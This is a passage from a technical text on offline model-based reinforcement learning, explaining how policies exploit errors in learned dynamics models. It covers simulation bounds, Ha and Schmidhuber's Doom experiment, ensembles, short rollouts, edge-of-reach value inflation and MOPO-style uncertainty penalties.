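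$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

$G$ is the model's error in next-state value. A prediction can get many details wrong and still give $G=0$ if the predicted state is worth as much as the real one.

Now imagine a run that uses the model for its first $k$ steps and the real system from then on, and let $W_k$ be its expected return. With $k=0$ the whole run is real, so $W_0=J(\pi)$. As $k$ grows, $W_k$ approaches the model return $\hat J(\pi)$. A run with $k$ model steps and a run with $k+1$ behave identically until they reach $(s_k,a_k)$. The model then supplies the next state in the longer case and the real system supplies it in the shorter one, after which both continue on the real system. If the reward formula is the same in both, their returns differ by

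$$W_{k+1}-W_k=\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb E\big[G(s_k,a_k)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy reaches after $k$ steps in the model. When these differences are added up, each intermediate $W_k$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[G(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

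If the model also predicts the reward, its reward errors along the rollout add to the gap.

Moving $J(\pi)$ to the right-hand side shows that the optimiser maximises the real return plus the accumulated errors. A policy can raise that total by controlling the system better or by reaching states where $G$ is positive, and the optimiser cannot distinguish the two. The valve example has only one step, and the value of the next state is the output, so without discounting the gap is $(a-2)^2-0.67$, as before.

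### Why a small error on the log is not enough

The lemma averages errors over the states that the new policy visits in the model. A held-out test averages them over the states in the log. To compare the two, let $\hat d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair in the model, and $d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)$ that pair's share of the log. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\max_{s,a}\frac{\hat d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)}\cdot\sum_{s,a}d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)\,\big|G(s,a)\big|.$$

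The sum on the right is the average error on the log. The ratio in front of it resembles the coverage ratio $C^\star$, with the trained policy in place of the best one, and it also has no upper limit.

For example, suppose the model overrates the next state by 10 in a condition that makes up a thousandth of the log, and is perfect everywhere else. The model's average error on the log is 0.01. If the new policy spends a tenth of its time in that condition, the model's average error under that policy is 1. With the discount factor of 0.972 that Hein and colleagues used, the model return is about 35 too high.

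A bound based on the model's error on the recorded data therefore needs a limit on how far the policy departs from that data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one such bound, which includes a term for the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy.

The simulation lemma avoids the issue by assuming a worst-case error. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance. One can then pair model and real runs so that they part ways with a probability of at most $\delta$ at each step. After $t$ steps they have parted with a probability of at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, runs that have parted differ by at most 1 per step, so

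$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\delta)^t\big)=\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 50, when the largest possible return is 100. The classical version of the lemma, whose bound grows with the square of the horizon, gives 99. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proved that the sharper bound cannot be improved in general. A model that is 99% right everywhere may therefore misjudge a policy's return by about half of the largest possible return. An engineer cannot measure $\delta$ from a log, because $\delta$ covers states and actions that the log does not contain.

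### An agent trained in a model of Doom

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported both scores for the same policies in an experiment on a level of the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the player's score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 plays of a game by a random policy. They compressed each image to 64 numbers and fitted a recurrent network that predicts the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They trained a small controller (1,088 weights) inside this model, then tested it in the game itself, which served as the real system.

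The model outputs a probability distribution over next states, and a temperature setting controls how randomly rollouts sample from it. Low temperatures make the model almost deterministic, and temperatures above 1 make it more random than the fitted distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and averaged the game scores over 100 plays.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
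|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with near-perfect model scores did no better in the game than a random policy, which scores 210 ± 108. Anyone who chose the temperature by model score would have picked 0.10, which produced the lowest game score of the five.

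At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did, so almost any policy could survive to the end and the controller had nothing to learn from. This failure was therefore not mainly a selection effect. Ha and Schmidhuber saw clearer exploitation in their early experiments, where the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts or made fireballs vanish as they formed. They thought such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the network's internal memory as an input.

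Adding randomness made the tricks less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the game than in the model and beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. But Ha and Schmidhuber found this temperature by testing controllers in the game, which an engineer with only a log cannot do. The random plays also covered this simple level well enough to fit a usable model, and Ha and Schmidhuber note that harder tasks would need fresh data from the improving policy.

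### One model or several

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed a policy overfitting its model during training. They used six simulated robots, with the MuJoCo simulator again standing in for the real system. Their algorithm collects data with the current policy, fits a neural network to all the data so far, improves the policy on trajectories predicted by that network, and repeats. Each round adds 3,000 time steps of data, or 6,000 for the humanoid.

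In one set of experiments, a third of the data was held out for validation, and model fitting stopped once the validation error no longer fell. Despite these usual precautions, a policy trained in a single model of a swimming robot overfitted to that model. By the end of a round of policy training, the policy's return in the model had risen and its real return had fallen. Validation could not prevent this because it tested the model only on recorded data, and training moved the policy away from that data. Stopping policy training early, based on the policy's score from other starting states, was not enough either, because the same model produced that score and tended to make the same errors.

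"Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization" replaced the single model with an ensemble fitted to the same data. The algorithm picks a model at random to predict each step of a rollout. After every five policy updates, it measures the share of models in which the policy has improved, and it ends the round if that share stays below 70%. A policy that exploits an error in only one model now gains little reward, because another model will probably predict the next step.

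Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the half-cheetah and ant robots, whose dynamics are harder to learn. How the algorithm combined the models also mattered. Using the mean or median prediction did not prevent overfitting, and performance on the half-cheetah declined late in training. The policy could also still exploit individual models when the algorithm kept one model for a whole rollout.

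This is good evidence that the failure occurs but weaker evidence that the remedy works in batch learning, because Kurutach and colleagues' algorithm refits the models after trying each policy on the simulated robot, which a fixed log does not allow. An ensemble also helps only where its members make different mistakes. In the valve example, separate lines fitted to each pair of records would all rise, so the optimiser would choose $a=10$ with any of the three.

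Researchers still report model exploitation in 2026. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a central concern, and *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of agents that pass through the walls of a simulated maze.

### Planning less far ahead

Since errors accumulate over the horizon, a policy trained over a shorter horizon has less error to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how much this helps. It defines exploitation as a reversed ranking, where policy $\pi$ earns a higher return than $\pi'$ in the real system but a lower return in the model. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that some pair is reversed unless the model ranks every pair of policies as the real system does, or all policies earn the same return in the model. The proof covers policies whose action probabilities can vary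 continuously, and the result still holds among near-optimal policies.

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also limits its size. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst-case model error of $\delta$, the model and the real system cannot disagree about a pair by more than $\varepsilon$ each if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this allows reversals of about $10{,}000\,\delta$, and at $\gamma=0.9$ of about $100\,\delta$. Shortening the horizon tenfold therefore tightens the guarantee a hundredfold.

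Shortening the horizon also changes the task, because a policy that ignores later rewards may be worse even in a perfect model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The evaluation discount is part of the task and is used to measure how good a policy is. The optimiser uses the planning discount inside the model, and the engineer may set it lower than the evaluation discount.

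Jiang and colleagues show that the planning discount limits how many policies the optimiser could return. At a discount of zero, only immediate rewards count, so the same policy is optimal whatever the dynamics (unless actions tie). As the discount approaches 1, more policies become optimal under some possible dynamics. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal if the discount is high enough. A low planning discount therefore restricts the optimiser much as a simpler model class restricts a regression. With little data, it leaves fewer policies that the optimiser could choose because of errors in the estimated dynamics.

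They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated systems of that size. For each system they simulated 1,000 logs at each log size of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, where each trajectory was ten steps of random actions. They estimated the dynamics and rewards from each log, found the best policy in the estimated model for each of a range of planning discounts, and measured each policy's loss in the true system at an evaluation discount of 0.99.

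Loss first fell and then rose as the planning discount increased. The best discount increased with the amount of data but averaged below about 0.65 at every log size, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead in a task with a horizon of 100. In a related test with known rewards, Jiang and colleagues found that the policy's return in the estimated model kept improving up to the full discount of 0.99, while its return in the true system peaked at a lower discount and then declined.

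These small systems probably favour short horizons, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten and the effects of a single decision fade within a few steps. The theory does not give a usable number either. Jiang and colleagues bound the loss by the sum of two terms, one for ignoring later rewards and one for the model's errors. At a planning discount of 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5, when the largest possible return is 100.

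They therefore suggest choosing the planning discount by cross-validation. The engineer splits the transitions into three parts, computes a policy from two of them, and scores it at the full evaluation discount in a model fitted to the third. In their experiments, this method came close to the best fixed discount at every log size. But their logs came from random actions. If a plant's controller never used a setting, all three parts of its log lack it, and the check may miss the resulting error.

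Short horizons may also explain why some systems show little exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a single task, a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and finds only small differences. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon is the likely reason, and that replanning at every step may also help.

When effects are delayed, a short horizon can hide the most important harm, such as the thermal stress from boost in the turbine simulation. With a planning discount of 0.65, harm 20 steps away is given less than a thousandth of its full weight, so the optimiser would overuse boost even in a perfect model. Many algorithms instead keep rollouts short and add a learned estimate of the value beyond the last step, but that estimate can itself be too high.

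## Training the policy on simulated rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which combines short rollouts with a learned value function. Many batch algorithms, including MOPO, build on it. The original version keeps collecting data from the system while it learns, a step the batch version omits.

### The standard loop

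1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the log. Janner and colleagues use seven networks, each predicting a distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Draw a start state at random from all the states in the log.
3. Run the current policy in the model for $k$ steps. At each step, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble makes the prediction.
4. Store the simulated transitions in a buffer and delete the oldest ones, which come from outdated versions of the policy.
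5. Draw a batch of transitions, a fixed share from the log and the rest from the buffer, and use it to update first the Q-function and then the policy.
6. Return to step 2 until a set number of updates is complete.

The Q-function update in step 5 moves the estimate for each transition towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The target uses the policy's own action in the next state, because finding the best of infinitely many actions would take too long. The policy update then shifts $\pi$ towards actions with higher Q-values. A typical batch implementation, in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024), simulates 50,000 rollouts per round, each one or five steps long, for 1,000 to 3,000 rounds.

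Because the Q-function estimates all the reward that follows the last step, rollouts can be much shorter than the task.

### Other ways to use the model

Policy-gradient methods can work without bootstrapping. Like the recurrent control networks described earlier, they use derivatives to adjust the policy's weights and increase the total reward of a long rollout. These methods have no value estimate to inflate, but the rollout must last as long as an action's effects. They suit accurate models and tasks in which those effects fade quickly. Janner and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind used shortened benchmark tasks because errors made long rollouts unreliable.

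Direct policy search needs no derivatives either. It scores many settings of the policy's parameters by running rollouts and moves towards the best ones, as Ha and Schmidhuber did for their Doom controller. This works well for policies with few parameters and for rewards with sudden jumps, such as a fine for crossing an emissions limit. Without a value function to estimate later rewards, it also needs long rollouts. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task three steps longer than the returns used for training, where a greedy policy is optimal for the shortened returns but not for the full task. More data would not help, because the shortened return is the wrong objective.

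A controller can replan at every step instead of using a trained policy, as the most successful method in the comparison by Hein and colleagues does. It searches the model for a good sequence of actions, applies only the first one, and searches again from the new state. Replanning suits plants slow enough to leave time for the search, and the operator can change the reward without retraining anything. Its main weakness is that it ignores what happens after the plan ends. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) describes MBPO's unlimited planning horizon as a strong advantage over replanning. Some batch planners add a value function to account for rewards after the plan ends, and use a policy that imitates the log to suggest actions.

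*BATS* (Char, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) relies on the model much less. It treats the log as a graph, with recorded states as nodes and recorded transitions as links. The algorithm uses the model only to plan short new links between recorded states, and it keeps a link if the predicted end point is close enough to its target. Because the graph is finite, the algorithm can compute the best policy on it exactly, and a neural network then learns to imitate that policy. Most steps on any path really happened, so long paths remain trustworthy. The method assumes a system without randomness and needs a log whose trajectories pass near one another.

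### Choosing the settings

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start rollouts from any time step in the log and supply the recorded history up to that point. If every rollout started at the beginning of a recorded trajectory, prediction errors would make most of them diverge before they reached the conditions found late in a run. As *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains, the log then determines both where the model is accurate and where rollouts begin. If a condition is rare in the log, the model predicts it poorly and few rollouts start from it. Drawing its states more often adds rollouts but does not improve the model.

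The choice of horizon $k$ is a trade-off. Janner and colleagues consider a run that follows the old policy on the real system and then switches to the new policy in the model for $k$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities, $\varepsilon_m$ the model's one-step error on states that the new policy visits, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. After simplification, their bound on how far the return of this run can exceed the new policy's real return is

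$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\varepsilon_m\Big].$$

As $k$ increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Adding one more step changes the bracket by $\varepsilon_m-\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$, which reduces it as long as $\varepsilon_m<\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a model error half as large as the policy difference, the best horizon is 69 steps.

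However, an engineer knows the model's error only on the log. The new policy visits different states, so the bound needs an extra $2\varepsilon_\pi$ per step, and the best horizon becomes zero. Janner and colleagues found that real models generalise better than this worst case, especially with more data, but an engineer still cannot use the formula to choose $k$ for a given log.

"When to Trust Your Model" tested rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Gradually lengthening rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. These tests used the original version of MBPO, which keeps collecting data instead of learning from a fixed batch.

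Longer rollouts may work better in the batch setting if the algorithm also penalises uncertainty. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an automated search to tune MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. MOPO originally used horizons of 1 or 5 steps. The search selected horizons of between 5 and 47 steps, with more than ten on nine datasets. The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The search also changed the type and weight of the penalty and the number of models, so the longer horizons account for only part of the improvement.

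Another option is to make fewer predictions per rollout. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) trains a model that takes a block of several actions and predicts the state at the end of the block. With blocks of ten actions, a 100-step rollout needs ten predictions instead of 100, but the policy has to commit to a whole block at a time.

A larger share of real data in each batch limits how much the policy can rely on the model. Recorded transitions contain no model errors, but they show only the old controller's actions. Sims and colleagues chose between 5% and 50% for each dataset and settled on 50% for eight of twelve. Ni and colleagues, whose algorithm has no uncertainty penalty, found that the common choice of 5% often performed poorly.

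Like the algorithm of Kurutach and colleagues, MBPO picks a new ensemble member at every step. Ni and colleagues keep one member for a whole rollout because they treat each member as a complete hypothesis about the system. Their policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognise which hypothesis fits its observations. A policy without memory cannot adapt this way, so switching members at every step is safer for it.

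If the reward formula is known, using it is better than learning a reward, which gives the policy one more thing to exploit. The same applies to the rule that ends an episode, such as a turbine's emergency shutdown. The algorithm must also distinguish termination from truncation. After a shutdown, no more reward follows, so the target is just $r$. When a rollout reaches its $k$-step limit, the real system would have continued, so the target must include the value of the next state. Confusing the two either credits the policy with reward after a shutdown or teaches it to ignore rewards beyond $k$ steps. Even a correct termination rule doesn't help if the model never predicts the states that trigger it, as happened with falls in the ANYmal models.

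Nothing in the log reliably shows when to stop training. Picking the checkpoint that scores best on the real system would give a flattering result that an engineer who has only the log could not reproduce. Lu and colleagues therefore report the average score over the last ten rounds of training and argue for prioritizing settings that train stably. Their point also applies to other benchmark results. Ni and colleagues, for example, state that they tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, and describe this as common practice.

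### States at the edge of reach

Even with a perfect model, the loop would have a flaw, because the algorithm uses the values of some states but never corrects them. Sims and colleagues call these states edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach them at step $k$ of a rollout but no policy can reach them earlier. In a stochastic model, the second condition is that every policy is extremely unlikely to reach them earlier.

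Suppose rollouts last three steps and the log contains state A, but not B, C or D. The fastest route from A to D is

$$A\to B\to C\to D.$$

This rollout adds three transitions to the buffer: A to B, B to C, and C to D. D appears only as a next state, because this rollout ends there and no other rollout can reach D with steps remaining, so the policy never tries an action in D. The buffer does contain an action taken in C, because this rollout continues past C, although a rollout that takes more steps to reach C may end there.

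Now suppose that every step earns a reward of 1 forever and $\gamma=0.99$. The true value of every state is then $1/(1-0.99)=100$. If the Q-function happens to rate the policy's action in D at 150, the updates give

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(C)&\leftarrow 1+0.99\cdot150=149.5,\\
Q(B)&\leftarrow 1+0.99\cdot149.5\approx149.0,\\
Q(A)&\leftarrow 1+0.99\cdot149.0\approx148.5.
\end{aligned}$$

Almost all of the error of 50 has reached A. Acting in D would give the policy a reward of 1 and start to lower the estimate, but the policy never acts there, so the error stays. The policy also favours actions with high estimates, so it learns to move toward the edge states whose values the Q-function overestimates most.

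The error can also grow. One neural network estimates all the values, so raising the estimate for C tends to raise the estimate for D, which raises the next target for C. If each increase of 1 in the estimate for C raises the estimate for D by 1.05, then each round multiplies the error by $0.99\cdot1.05\approx1.04$, and after 500 rounds the error is more than a hundred million times its original size.

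With one-step rollouts, every predicted state outside the log is at the edge. Longer rollouts move the edge outwards and reduce its influence, because an error at the end of a $k$-step rollout reaches the start state with weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 0.95 for five steps, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. This is partly why Ni and colleagues use rollouts of up to several hundred steps.

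Simulated rollouts correct the inflated values that model-free methods give to actions missing from the log, but only in states the policy reaches before the last step of a rollout.

Sims and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a simple task of moving a point around a plane. The rollouts used the exact dynamics but lasted only 10 steps, while the full task lasted 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds, then began to drift towards places it had never visited. When it reached edge states after about 160 rounds, the Q-values exploded and performance collapsed. The final policy moved the point towards an arbitrary place at the edge, regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues replaced the value estimates at edge states with the correct values, the policy learned the task, even though this correction affected only 0.4% of the states seen in training.

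### Training in a perfect model

To test whether the same thing happens on standard benchmarks, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator that stands in for the real system and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. They compared the results with those of MOBILE, a leading method that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero and all methods that use such a penalty become the same algorithm.

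The table shows D4RL scores for three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data were collected while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data come from both a partly trained policy and an expert. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
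| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
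| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. The drop was much smaller on HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores barely changed. Model exploitation cannot explain the drop, since a perfect model has no errors to exploit. The switch also removed the penalty, so the penalty must have been doing more than compensating for model errors.

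Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties work on these benchmarks mainly because they happen to discourage visits to edge states. This is plausible, because states far from the log tend to be both uncertain and hard to reach. The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Disagreement among several Q-functions is high at edge states, but its correlation with MOPO's penalty was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

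### Reach-aware value learning

RAVL, short for reach-aware value learning, trains $N$ Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

$$Q_n(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big),\qquad n=1,\dots,N.$$

The Q-functions agree at states where they have had plenty of training, so taking the minimum changes little there. They have had no training at edge states, so their estimates vary widely and the lowest is usually not inflated. If three Q-functions give D values of 60, 90 and 150, the target for C is $1+0.99\cdot60=60.4$ instead of 149.5. This is below the true value of 100, so the policy will tend to avoid D even if D is a good state. An extra term in the loss keeps the Q-functions from becoming too similar.

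EDAC, a model-free method, uses the same minimum, but there it discourages any action that differs much from the recorded ones. RAVL's rollouts include the policy's own actions throughout, so the minimum mostly affects states at the edge of what the rollouts reach. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the controller that produced the recorded data.

With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. With learned models and no uncertainty penalty, it averaged 77.3 over twelve datasets, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0. Almost all runs used ten Q-functions, but Hopper medium-expert needed 30. Sims and colleagues estimate that RAVL takes about 70% less total computing time than MOBILE, mostly because it needs fewer rounds on most datasets.

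Sims and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of these results: the dynamics models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate, so edge states cause most of the trouble there. A model of a real plant may have much larger errors, which RAVL does not directly address. RAVL can be combined with an uncertainty penalty, and it worked better with one than without on a benchmark where the robot's state comes from camera images.

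### Telling the two failures apart

Inflated values at edge states and model exploitation leave different traces in the training records.

| Check | Edge-of-reach problem | Model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Can grow without limit | Roughly match the model return |
| Rewards in the rollouts | Ordinary | Often higher than the real system would give |
| Effect of a more accurate model | None, or worse if a penalty shrinks with it | Usually better |
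| Effect of longer rollouts | Usually better | Often worse |

Sims and colleagues used the first two checks on the basic loop without a penalty. The Q-values grew beyond $10^{10}$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the rollouts averaged only 4.89 on HalfCheetah medium, 2.37 on Hopper mixed and 3.96 on Walker2d medium-expert, close to the 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics. Since the model was not inflating the rewards, the growth in Q-values had to come from how the values were estimated.

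An engineer can run a similar check without the real system. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, no true value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so any estimate above that limit is wrong. For a more sensitive test, the engineer can run the policy in the model for several hundred steps, add up the discounted rewards and compare the total with the Q-value of the first state and action. If the Q-value is much higher, the error is in the value function, even if the estimate is below the limit.

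Model exploitation is harder to confirm from a log, because the real rewards for the new policy's actions are unknown. A predicted reward far above any in the log, as in the valve example, is suspicious but doesn't prove an error, since a good new policy should also earn more than the old one. Exploitation can also occur with ordinary rewards, as in the Doom experiment, where the reward for each step was correct and only the monsters' behaviour was wrong.

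## Penalising the policy where the model is uncertain

A policy gains less from the model's errors if every step into badly modelled conditions costs it reward. MOPO, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the standard loop of short rollouts and changes the reward of each simulated transition:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model is for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. The policy can still move outside the recorded conditions, but only where the predicted gain exceeds the penalty. Many model-free batch methods instead keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which limits how far it can improve on the old controller.

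### Deriving the penalty

By the telescoping lemma, a policy's model return exceeds its real return by the discounted sum of $\gamma G(s,a)$ along its rollouts, where $G$ is the model's error in next-state value. Subtracting these errors step by step turns the model return into the real one:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(r(s_k,a_k)-\gamma G(s_k,a_k)\big)\Big].$$

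An engineer who knew $G$ could therefore train a policy in a wrong model without the policy exploiting the model's errors. But $G$ depends on the real dynamics and on the policy's value on the real system, both unknown. Yu and colleagues replace $G$ with an upper bound that depends on the error in the predicted next state.

One such bound compares probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so

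$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. This needs almost no assumptions, but it is crude. In a system without randomness, a prediction that misses the real next state by a hair has a total variation distance of 1, the same as a prediction that is completely wrong.

A bound based on the size of the miss avoids this. If the values of two states never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the states, then in a system and model without randomness

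$$|G(s,a)|\le L\,\|\hat s'-s'\|.$$

The price is an assumption about $L$ that, as Yu and colleagues note, an engineer generally cannot verify.

Both bounds have the form $|G(s,a)|\le c\,d(s,a)$, with a constant $c$ and a measure $d$ of the model's error. Now let $u(s,a)$ be any function that is never smaller than $d(s,a)$, and set $\lambda=\gamma c$. Then $\gamma|G|$ never exceeds $\lambda u$, and

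$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(r(s_k,a_k)-\lambda u(s_k,a_k)\big)\Big]=\tilde J(\pi).$$

The penalised model return $\tilde J$ is a lower bound on the real return of every policy, because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate caused by the model's errors. An optimiser that maximises $\tilde J$ therefore gains nothing by exploiting those errors.

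### The guarantee

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted total of $u$ that a policy $\pi$ collects in the model. Yu and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \sup_\pi\big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

In words, take any policy at all, and subtract from its real return twice the total penalty it would pay in the model. The learned policy earns at least what is left. The proof is one line, valid for every $\pi$:

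$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)\ge J(\pi)-2\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi).$$

The learned policy's real return is at least its penalised return. Because $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised return, this is at least the penalised return of $\pi$. The equality follows from the definition of the penalty. The last step uses the lemma again, since the return of $\pi$ under the model is below its real return by at most $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$.

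The guarantee is most useful when $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, which here is the old controller. The model should be fairly accurate where that controller operated, so $u$ should be small there and the learned policy should perform almost as well as the controller, or better. If the log also covers the conditions that the best policy would visit, the learned policy comes close to the best. Otherwise, the guarantee ensures little more than the old controller's performance.

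The guarantee can be empty even when the model is 99% right. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and the total variation bound, $\lambda$ is 99. If the next-state probabilities are off by 0.01 everywhere and $u$ equals this error, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. The term $2\lambda\varepsilon_u$ is then 198, while the highest possible discounted return is 100.

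### Where practice departs from the proof

The proof requires a $u$ that never underestimates the model's error, and nobody knows how to compute one from a log. MOPO takes its estimate from the ensemble in the standard loop:

$$u(s,a)=\max_{i}\,\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|,$$

the largest predicted standard deviation among the networks. That is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is unreliable away from the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee and justify it by its results.

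They also tune $\lambda$ instead of deriving it. For most datasets, they tried rollouts of 1 and 5 steps with $\lambda$ set to 1 and 5, and kept the combination whose final policy scored best in the simulator that stands in for the real system. An engineer who has only a log cannot choose $\lambda$ this way. The theoretical value doesn't help either, because the right $\lambda$ depends on how far the heuristic $u$ under- or overestimates the error.

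The proof also assumes that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest penalised return over the full horizon. MOPO instead simulates only a few steps and uses a learned value function to estimate the return after them. Penalised methods collapse when the true dynamics replace the learned model, which suggests that the penalty also hides errors in the value function.

### The valve with a penalty

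The valve example shows what tuning $\lambda$ involves. The log covers settings from 1 to 3, the model predicts an output of $3.33+6a$, and the plant produces $10a-a^2$. Suppose the engineer subtracts $\lambda(a-3)^2$ for settings above 3. The penalised output stops rising where $6=2\lambda(a-3)$, so the optimiser chooses

$$a=3+\frac3\lambda,$$

or 10, the end of the valve's range, if $\lambda$ is too small for this formula to apply.

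| $\lambda$ | Chosen setting | Model output | Penalised model output | Plant output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 57.3 | 39.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 39.3 | 30.3 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

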